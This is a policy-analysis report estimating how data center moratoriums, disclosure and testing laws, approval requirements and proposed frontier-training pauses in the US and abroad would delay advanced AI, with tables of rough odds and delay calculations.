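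The restrictions also lasted where most people could easily do without the technology. Utilities could burn coal, and European shoppers could buy ordinary food at about the same price. By 2026 many companies depended on AI, and investors were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. A country could still forgo the next model and keep the present ones, which would be a smaller loss to users than giving up AI. But the companies that had borrowed to build data centers would fight hard against this, and the government would worry about China.

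Years of safe experiments after the initial scare made the rules on recombinant DNA look excessive. A safe record may be less reassuring for AI, because each model is more capable than the one before, so the safety of earlier models is weak evidence that later ones will be safe. Repeated incidents, even small ones, would keep up the pressure for regulation.

Public fear might become law even without an event that harms people, since Europeans restricted genetically modified crops without one. But official reassurances had recently failed in Europe. Americans already distrust AI companies, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. A serious AI accident that a company had said was impossible would combine harm to people with a failed reassurance.

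### Rough odds of a federal limit

The figures below are guesses, based on these steps, at the odds that a federal law limiting or delaying frontier training will be in force by the end of 2027. A major AI disaster, one that kills people or does enormous damage in the United States, is a separate case because it would change every step before enforcement.

| Step | Without a disaster | After a disaster |
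|---|---|---|
| Congress passes such a bill | 20% | 60% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 30% | 60% |
| It takes effect in time and developers comply | 70% | 70% |
| All three | 4% | 25% |

If the chance of such a disaster in that period is 20%, the overall odds are about 8%, and more than half of that comes from the disaster case. Doubling the chance of a disaster raises the odds to about 13%. Further shifts in the polls matter less unless they occur among Republicans, because the missing votes would have to come from Republican senators.

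A law that only required testing or incident reports would be several times as likely, because Trump hasn't ruled out signing one. Restrictions on data centers don't depend on him, because developers need local permission to build and opponents can block a project by getting the county to refuse permission.

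## Checking whether a data center moratorium delays anything

A county moratorium on data center approvals slows AI development only if it makes some data center open later. Most American moratoriums so far haven't delayed one. This is hard to tell from published figures because two widely quoted counts of the backlash seem to contradict each other.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centers, looked at more than 300 local moratoriums and a statewide pause in New York and expected them to delay only three projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, those three would draw about 2.3 gigawatts in total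 (a large nuclear reactor produces about one), while SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of data centers to come online in the United States in 2027.

### What each count includes

Data Center Watch counts projects and their dollar value. Because announcing a data center costs little, its total can include projects that would never have opened. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes Data City, a planned five-gigawatt campus whose developer promised the first 300 megawatts in 2026. Satellite images show no sign of construction. If a county had rejected Data City, a tally of announcements would have included a five-gigawatt loss, even though AI companies would have lost no computing capacity.

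SemiAnalysis starts with the data centers it expects to open and asks whether a moratorium would change their opening dates. It begins to take a project seriously when the developer has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. This method comes closer to measuring delay, but the 2.3-gigawatt figure excludes projects that opponents stop by means other than a moratorium, as well as a permit pause in Texas that began in September.

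Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI research and security-testing firm, and charges for its detailed report, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*. The report is easier to sell if opposition looks like a growing threat. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to technology companies, energy firms and Wall Street investors, many of whom profit if the building boom continues. But those customers could also lose money if a forecast is too high, so SemiAnalysis has a reason to get the dates right.

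### Five tests

A moratorium has to pass all five of these tests to move a project's opening date.

| Test | How a project can escape |
|---|---|
| It reaches the site | Brownsville, Texas, removed the land for a planned SpaceX data center from its city limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply there |
| It is in force | Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban |
| It overlaps the schedule | The project already has its approvals, or won't need them until the moratorium has expired |
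| It covers the use | A Google campus in Michigan is on land already zoned for data processing |
| Nothing else would hold the project up for as long | The developer is still waiting for transformers or a grid connection |

The schedule test rules out delay for more capacity than any other test, because moratoriums almost always block new applications and leave existing approvals in place. When SemiAnalysis did its audit, buildings were already going up for 22 of the 38 gigawatts due in 2027, and developers had financed most of the rest and begun work on the sites.

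The last test is whether the project would have been delayed anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and that most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive. A one-year moratorium adds no delay if the developer would have spent that year waiting for a transformer. Projects also often run late without a moratorium. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, although SemiAnalysis thinks the firm behind that figure tracks too many speculative projects.

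The number of moratoriums in a state is a poor guide to how much they delay. Michigan has 45, but they affect almost none of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open. Some towns elsewhere have banned data centers that nobody had proposed, as Bisnow notes of Mansfield, Massachusetts. Ordinary permitting can still cause trouble in Michigan, where a Microsoft project "faces an uncertain future," according to The Week's *Data centers*.

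New York's pause has more effect than a county moratorium because a developer can't avoid it by moving to the next county. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on July 14 that denies permits to very large AI data centers until they pass an environmental and economic review. The order runs until July 2027, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*. SemiAnalysis expects it to delay 0.8 gigawatts of capacity. In June, the legislature passed a stricter bill that would have covered data centers of 20 megawatts or more and also barred them from starting operations, so it could have delayed even finished buildings.

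In Pennsylvania, a township adopted a moratorium before the developer NorthPoint had applied for the zoning exception it needed. The moratorium covered the site and the proposed use, and was in force when NorthPoint needed a decision. Local approval has slipped to 2027, and SemiAnalysis found no other obstacle that would have delayed the project as long. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project, so the moratorium has delayed this capacity but not eliminated it.

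### From gigawatts to weeks

The 2.3 gigawatts can be converted into a delay for frontier AI in four steps.

1. Divide 2.3 by 38. The moratoriums hold up about 6% of a year's American additions, or three weeks of building.
2. Allow for the rest of the world. SemiAnalysis expects about 50 gigawatts of additions worldwide in 2027, so the loss is 4.6% of the total.
3. Compare the loss with all the compute in use. If AI compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's additions make up 60% of the stock at the end. The stock would then be 2.8% short, which normal growth makes up in 11 days.
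4. Apply the delay rule's allowance for progress that doesn't depend on more compute. The delay in ability is then about 7 to 11 days.

This estimate assumes that every gigawatt is equally useful for AI and that all 2.3 are still missing at the end of 2027. It also depends on SemiAnalysis's forecast. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) mentions an investor, Brad Gerstner, who thinks only about 25 gigawatts will get built in 2027. If he is right, the 2.3 gigawatts would be 9% of that year's additions, or almost five weeks of building. But if so little gets built, other obstacles must be holding up many projects, and a moratorium is less likely to be what delays any one of them.

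The delay to frontier training could be shorter than 7 to 11 days, because developers can put their best chips into the buildings that do open and give customers less compute. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also think that a shortage of memory and processors could replace buildings and power as the main limit on AI in 2027 or 2028. Delaying a building would then reduce compute little, if at all.

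Moratoriums would have a larger effect if they hit the newest campuses, because the largest training runs need many chips close together. Forty campuses account for more than 24 gigawatts of the data center capacity due in 2027, an average of about 600 megawatts each. If a leading AI company planned to use one of these for its next training run, a six-month delay could set that company back by months, although rivals' progress would limit the effect on the frontier.

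### Two pauses in Texas

About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is in Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). The state paused data centers in two ways in 2026, and news reports have often confused the two.

The grid pause began on August 3, when Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections. The state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), responded by suspending approvals to switch on data centers of 75 megawatts or more. It also suspended Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users.

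The permit pause began on September 21, when Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to halt data center permits until ERCOT finished the audit. The pause also affected data centers that planned to generate their own electricity, because gas plants need air permits.

Much of the paperwork for data centers in Texas continued after Abbott's pause. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes 35 actions that two watchdog groups found in TCEQ's records from the following weeks. The agency fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified seven emissions estimates and issued three public notices. Abbott's office said that the pause applied to approving permits, not to processing them, and that the agency had approved none. The stormwater approvals are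 hard to reconcile with that statement, because data centers need them before clearing land. In any case, a project whose review continues during the pause loses less time than the pause lasts.

TCEQ resumed normal reviews on November 16, eight weeks after the pause began and 13 days after Abbott lost re-election. The first new permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center project at Starbase, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

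The grid pause had not publicly ended by November 28, according to the National Law Review. It could cause delays sooner than a permit pause, because it can leave a finished building without power. But it didn't stop everything. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, but Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

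ERCOT is due to file its audit by December 10, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss it on December 17. As of December 3, developers of 95% of the more than 400 projects had answered the survey, but developers of only six had agreed to let the state publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). One of ERCOT's two reports will cover effects on communities, and the other will confirm which projects remain in Batch Zero.

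The second report matters more for AI timelines because it will help separate real projects from speculative ones. In August, ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. In September, ERCOT put 204 projects (66 gigawatts) in its top tier and excluded 373 projects (302 gigawatts) from the study. A pause reported as affecting 474 gigawatts would therefore mostly stop projects that nobody will build.

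### What another Texas pause would delay

Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor on January 19, has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. An environmental policy expert says in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) that extending Abbott's pause is largely within her authority. Ending the industry's tax breaks and giving communities a say over projects will probably require votes from both the Republican Senate and the Democratic House. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects the state has already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

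The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31. A majority of senators have already signed on to a bill that would set new rules on water, cooling, the grid and tax breaks, effective September 1. If Hinojosa waits for those rules, her pause would last a little over seven months.

Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates how much capacity would open at least three months late in several scenarios. Rystad expects the United States to add 121 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 a year. The last column converts gigawatts into weeks at that rate.

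| What Texas does | Capacity delayed | Weeks of American building |
|---|---|---|
| No new pause | About 1 GW nationwide | 2 |
| Pause until September 2027 | About 3 GW | 5 |
| Same pause, but agencies take 6 to 8 months to resume approvals | About 7 GW | 12 |
| Pause lasts another year | Over 10 GW | 17 or more |

How quickly agencies resume approvals matters almost as much as how long the pause lasts. Rystad normally assumes that approvals take about two months to resume, and a backlog could easily make that longer. Developers can reduce the delay by applying for stormwater permits before January 19, so they can at least clear land. Air permits take too long for most developers to get one in time.

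Even in the last scenario, Rystad expects the country to have 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, with most of the delayed capacity opening by the end of 2030. Slow construction causes more delay, already pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, SemiAnalysis (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) is more worried about Texas than about the local moratoriums. It expects the United States to add 62 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028, close to 30% of it in Texas. Most of the 2028 projects haven't started construction. If every Texas project due that year opened six months late, the country would be about nine gigawatts short at the end of 2028, equal to nearly eight weeks of national construction at that year's pace. This is an upper bound, because some projects already have their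 permits.

The two firms disagree far more about how much the country will build than about what a moratorium would do. Rystad expects about 72 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 together, while SemiAnalysis expects about 100. Anyone who compares one firm's forecast without a moratorium to the other's forecast with one could mistake that 28-gigawatt difference for the moratorium's effect.

### The November votes

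Voters approved limits on data centers in 44 of 45 local ballot measures in November, with median support of about 77%, according to *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026). Support was about as high in counties Trump won as in those he lost. These measures have to pass the same five tests as any other moratorium. Local bans in Ohio could block about one gigawatt, according to Rystad, but it is unclear whether they apply to projects that are already approved.

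Larger figures appeared after the election. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) also warns that the results don't mean the end of the boom. Jassem (2026), in *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure*, reports that Democrats flipped governorships in states with 37% of planned capacity. Rystad's 77% covers every state that will have a Democratic governor, including those whose governors don't plan to stop any projects. Only 16% of the capacity Rystad expects to be built still needs approval, and a pause would delay only part of that.

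Investors still reacted strongly to the election. By midday on November 5, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 5%, and Morgan Stanley's index of neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, had fallen 12%, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for construction the next year. A fall in share prices doesn't measure delay, and investors had other reasons to worry about AI spending. But if OpenAI ordered fewer data centers because of the election, it would have less compute even if no moratorium applied to its sites.

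### Indirect effects

**Relocation** makes a moratorium's national effect smaller than its local one. In October Amazon dropped a plan for four data center buildings in Loudoun County, Virginia, on land that had cost it $427 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). Amazon can build elsewhere, but moving takes time because a new site needs its own power and permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that large developers prepare for having to move by holding land in several places.

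**On-site power** lets developers avoid a pause on grid connections, and about half of the capacity planned in Texas will generate at least some of its own electricity. But a freeze on air permits blocks this option too, and gas plants also need pipelines. Oracle planned to power a Stargate campus in New Mexico with its own gas turbines. Permit reviews were delayed after the state received more than 7,000 comments, so Oracle switched to fuel cells. These also needed gas, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of when the campus will first have power from 2027 to 2029. This two-year delay is longer than most moratoriums would cause, and the count of 2.3 gigawatts doesn't include it.

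Deterred projects are the hardest to count, because a developer may never announce a site it expects to lose. The length of the queue for grid connections is misleading, because Nieboer expects developers to apply in more places as each application becomes less likely to succeed, so the queue could grow while construction slows. Construction starts and equipment orders are better evidence. According to SemiAnalysis, the largest technology companies were starting more construction in October than ever before.

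**Higher financing costs** may outlast the moratoriums. From January, Virginia will require large power users to sign 14-year contracts and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Rystad expects such terms to hit speculators hardest, because they have to commit before they know whether anyone will use the site. A leading developer can more easily afford them. Nieboer estimates that leaving delivered chips without power costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt a year, so even the maximum collateral equals only one or two months of that cost.

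## How long rules, pauses and bans would delay advanced AI

How long a law delays advanced AI depends mostly on what it forbids. A data center moratorium has little effect on a developer that already has its chips, but a law restricting AI models could stop that developer the day it took effect.

Disclosure and testing requirements have caused frontier developers little visible delay so far. Requiring approval before release mainly delays public access. A 12-month American pause on frontier training would probably delay later milestones by only about two to seven months, because developers would keep accumulating chips and ideas during the pause.

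### Disclosure and testing duties

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document each model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but no official has to approve the model before release.

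An amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay helps companies that sell AI for those uses but hardly affects frontier training, which the high-risk rules don't cover.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, describe their tests when they release a model and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, according to figures from its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI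 限速”倡议*.

Companies can also treat disclosure as a formality. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept a different one for its own use.

Federal rules require even less. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a process for sharing models with the government before release, but participation is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

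Nobody appears to have measured how these rules affect frontier research. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled after the European duties began, so any slowdown must have been small compared with other changes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, so testing duties have not prevented frequent releases either.

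Privacy law has had clearer effects on release dates. Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator delayed the EU release of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023, almost four months after its release in the United States and Britain. Italy's regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks that spring. The developers could go on training models during these delays.

### What regulation did to French companies

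The best-known estimate of how regulation affects innovation comes from a study of French labor law. When a company reaches 50 employees, it takes on many extra duties, including setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) found unusually little patenting among companies just below that size. When foreign demand for their products grew, those companies also increased their patenting less than others. The economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5%.

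If AI progress slowed by 5%, a milestone one year away would arrive less than three weeks late, and a milestone three years away would arrive about two months late.

The French figure is a weak guide to AI. Companies innovated less partly because they avoided growing to 50 employees, and no frontier developer will stay that small to escape a rule. A closer parallel would be a developer that keeps its training run just under 10²⁵ operations. The French rules also mostly discouraged minor inventions.

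Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had a much larger effect on small developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Frontier developers can afford lawyers, so costly rules may drive out smaller competitors without slowing the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argues that Anthropic's proposals would let the largest companies write the rules and keep others out.

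### Approval before release

In China, Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had cleared it. Baidu spent some of those five months improving the product, so the review alone delayed the release by less than that.

Whether a review slows development depends on whether the developer can work on its next model while waiting. Suppose each model takes six months to build and each review takes three. If work can continue during the review, every release comes three months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer has to wait for a decision, each generation takes nine months instead of six. Development then runs at two thirds of its previous pace, and a milestone four generations away arrives a year late.

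A company that delays a release for long can lose its lead. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and CEO Dario Amodei said this probably gave up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But Anthropic's research was speeding up that year, so withholding a model from customers didn't stop work on later ones.

Amodei has since asked Congress to slow the research itself. Under his plan, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days.

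Developers could keep using older models during the wait, so their AI help would be two or three months out of date. METR's findings allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 over a year, and AI help supplied 0.8 of that increase at an even rate, then using help three months older would lower the present pace by 0.2, or 10%. Using help two months older would lower it by about 7%. Over a year, developers would lose three to five weeks of progress, or less than a week under Anthropic's 14-day version of the waiting period.

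The rule delays development more if AI's help starts improving faster, because a three-month-old model is then a poorer substitute for the latest one. The rule is meant to have this effect, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

### What the superintelligence bill would stop

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It combines a temporary pause with permanent bans and uses different tests for each.

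The proposed pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

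The permanent ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. According to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the version they introduced covers AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Dropping "match" would let developers build somewhat more capable systems before breaking the law.

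Another clause could affect developers much sooner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill also bans developing, deploying, funding or possessing any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive people, and to help design biological weapons. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research, so by their description the ban would cover models now in daily use.

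Individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. Few American developers would risk that. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would make developers join a federal testing program before deployment. By contrast, its minimum fine is $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki. A year of minimum fines would be less than half a percent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public.

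Nobody can list exactly which models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. If the number grows by a steady percentage between those figures, there are about 50 to 80 today. The flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are almost certainly among them, since outside estimates put even GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice the threshold.

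Some strong models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's published figures imply that the base model for R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Better methods would bring more strong models below it. If they multiply effective compute by 3.5 a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a run of 10²⁵ operations could match today's run of 10²⁶ in about 22 months. Their uncertainty range implies anywhere from eight months to more than three years, so the annual adjustment matters a great deal.

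Other proposals give the government less power to halt training. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban self-improving models until an agency approved them, and would require licenses for training and deployment, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026).

A draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden so much state law that thezvi did not think it clearly better than no bill (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic agreed to reword the part on state laws. Amodei's November proposal is stronger because it would let regulators block training and internal use,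 and let states add stricter rules.

| Proposal | What developers could not do without approval | Main way to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release a covered model, after a pause on all frontier training | Prison, forced dissolution |
| Khanna's planned bill | Train or release a frontier model | Refusing a license |
| Amodei's November proposal | Go beyond set levels of capability without better safety | A regulator's order |
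| Anthropic's leaked draft | Nothing | A court finding of imminent catastrophe |

The length of the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast the government can set up an AI department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, 30 months after the law passed. An AI department might move faster in an emergency, but a requirement to be "fully staffed" could delay it for years.

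### A 12-month pause in numbers

Suppose the United States forbids frontier training for 12 months. A training run normally takes three months, and growth in compute and better methods each supply half of all progress. During the pause, a share *c* of normal chip growth continues, and researchers working below the threshold improve methods at a share *r* of the normal rate. Once the first new models are finished:

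lasting delay = 12 months × (1 − (c + r) ÷ 2)

If chips arrive as usual and research runs at half pace, *c* is 1 and *r* is 0.5. Developers end the pause with a full year of extra compute and six months of better methods, so their next models are only three months behind the baseline. This catch-up growth would look like a jump, with about 12 months of normal progress arriving in a single model. Testers would get less warning of new abilities than from a series of smaller steps.

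The pause delays near milestones more than distant ones. A milestone due six months into the pause can't arrive until month 15, when the first new training runs finish, so it is at least nine months late.

| Chip growth during the pause | Research below the threshold | Delay of a milestone due in month 6 | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 9 months | None |
| Normal | Half pace | 9 months | 3 months |
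| Normal | Stopped | 9 months | 6 months |
| Half | Half pace | 9 months | 6 months |
| Stopped | Stopped | 12 months | 12 months |
| Stopped, then six months to rebuild | Stopped | 18 months | 18 months |

During a pause, chips would probably keep arriving at first, since companies have already ordered them and could use them to serve customers with existing models. But investors would pay for fewer new chips if they expected the pause to last. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an earlier buildup of resources that AI could later use. Factories for graphics chips, digital text and computerized workplaces existed before ChatGPT, and they helped AI computing capacity grow about a thousandfold after the start of 2022.

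Research could also continue, because most experiments are much smaller than 10²⁵ operations. It would slow down if researchers could no longer fine-tune the best models, and slow further if the precursor clause took away their AI agents. With *c* between 0.5 and 1 and *r* between 0.25 and 0.75, the lasting delay is between 1.5 and 7.5 months, and the midpoints give 4.5 months. The ranges for *c* and *r* are guesses, but they suggest that a one-year pause would delay advanced AI by less than a year.

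Amodei has written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). By the middle estimate, the pause would have to last 32 months to delay those models by a year. Safety researchers could still study existing models throughout the pause, so they can gain more time than the delay itself.

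A pause can delay advanced AI by longer than the pause itself if developers lose things that take time to replace. Engineers might leave the field, and chipmakers might cancel new fabs because nobody had ordered their output. A long queue for approvals after the pause would add to the delay. Announcing the law months in advance would shorten the delay, since developers could rush to finish training before it took effect.

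### When others keep going

Some frontier work could move abroad. About 28% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone outside the United States, but much of that is in China or belongs to American cloud companies. If work abroad raised *r* by 0.25 and American developers could use the results, the lasting delay would shrink by a month and a half.

Chinese developers are about seven months behind American developers on average. If American developers paused for 12 months, Chinese developers working at full speed would catch up in month seven and be five months ahead by the end. They would probably take longer, because they would have no new American models to copy. At half speed, they would still be a month behind when the pause ended.

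If the lasting American delay was 4.5 months, catch-up growth would put American developers ahead again soon after the pause, but their lead over Chinese developers would be about two and a half months instead of seven. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might pull ahead, but that worry applies mainly to a long pause. By the middle estimate, a three-year American pause would delay American models by 13.5 months, but the world's frontier by only about seven months if Chinese developers kept working at full speed.

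A single company's pause has even less effect on the frontier. In November, Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said this would make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). With normal chip growth and research at half pace, the formula gives a lasting delay of about a week and a half, though Amodei's remark suggests it may be longer.

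Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has delayed training, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. Tech Trenches still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### The six-month pause that never happened

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, called on developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). No major developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

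The frontier nevertheless moved slowly for a while, and GPT-4 kept its lead for about a year. This is more likely because OpenAI's competitors needed that long to catch up than because the pause worked, although test scores alone would fit either explanation. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

The six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, proposed in a March 2023 open letter, would probably have had little lasting effect. Only OpenAI had a model at that level, so its competitors could have kept training until they caught up. AI companies would have kept receiving new chips, and researchers could have developed new methods on smaller models. The letter may have had more effect by making the idea of a pause respectable, though other events of 2023 also drew attention to AI's dangers.

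Companies later made their own conditional promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if AI outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI said they would halt development in some circumstances, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Thezvi recounts a critic's complaint that Anthropic's newer policy drops its commitment to stop unilaterally. Forecasters should therefore give such promises little weight unless someone outside the company can enforce them.

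### Could countries verify a limit?

An international agreement could prevent rivals from catching up during a pause. If China joined a three-year pause on the terms above, the lasting delay to frontier AI would be 13.5 months instead of about seven. Talks between the US and China have not produced such an agreement, and any agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

Arms control shows how hard it can be to check that countries are following an agreement. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after joining.

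Large training runs are easier to find than germs, because they need many chips and a lot of power. An Nvidia H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A three-month run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 H100s and perhaps 45 megawatts. Inspectors could look for unusual power use, examine data centers and trace chip sales.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 3,200 H100s and less than five megawatts, which a developer could hide inside an ordinary data center. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that chips equivalent to 290,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, enough for about 90 such runs at once. The threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill might therefore work inside the United States, where employees can report violations, but be too low to enforce through a treaty that relied on counting chips.

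Inspectors also can't see new methods that get more from the same compute, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the compute limit or find a way to measure what models can do. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which could at least give inspectors practice before the two countries tried to limit training.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

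On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits and not exceed them until they could understand and monitor their models better. The limits would be measured mainly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores meaning better predictions.

Eight days later, OpenAI extended the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a series of limits on how far AI may exceed people and would require developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, without knowing whether competitors were following similar standards. The proposal lacked a definite milestone, a way to measure it and somebody to verify it, according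 to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Kaplan replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity measures pretraining, but developers can then improve a model greatly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. He compared pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

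| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

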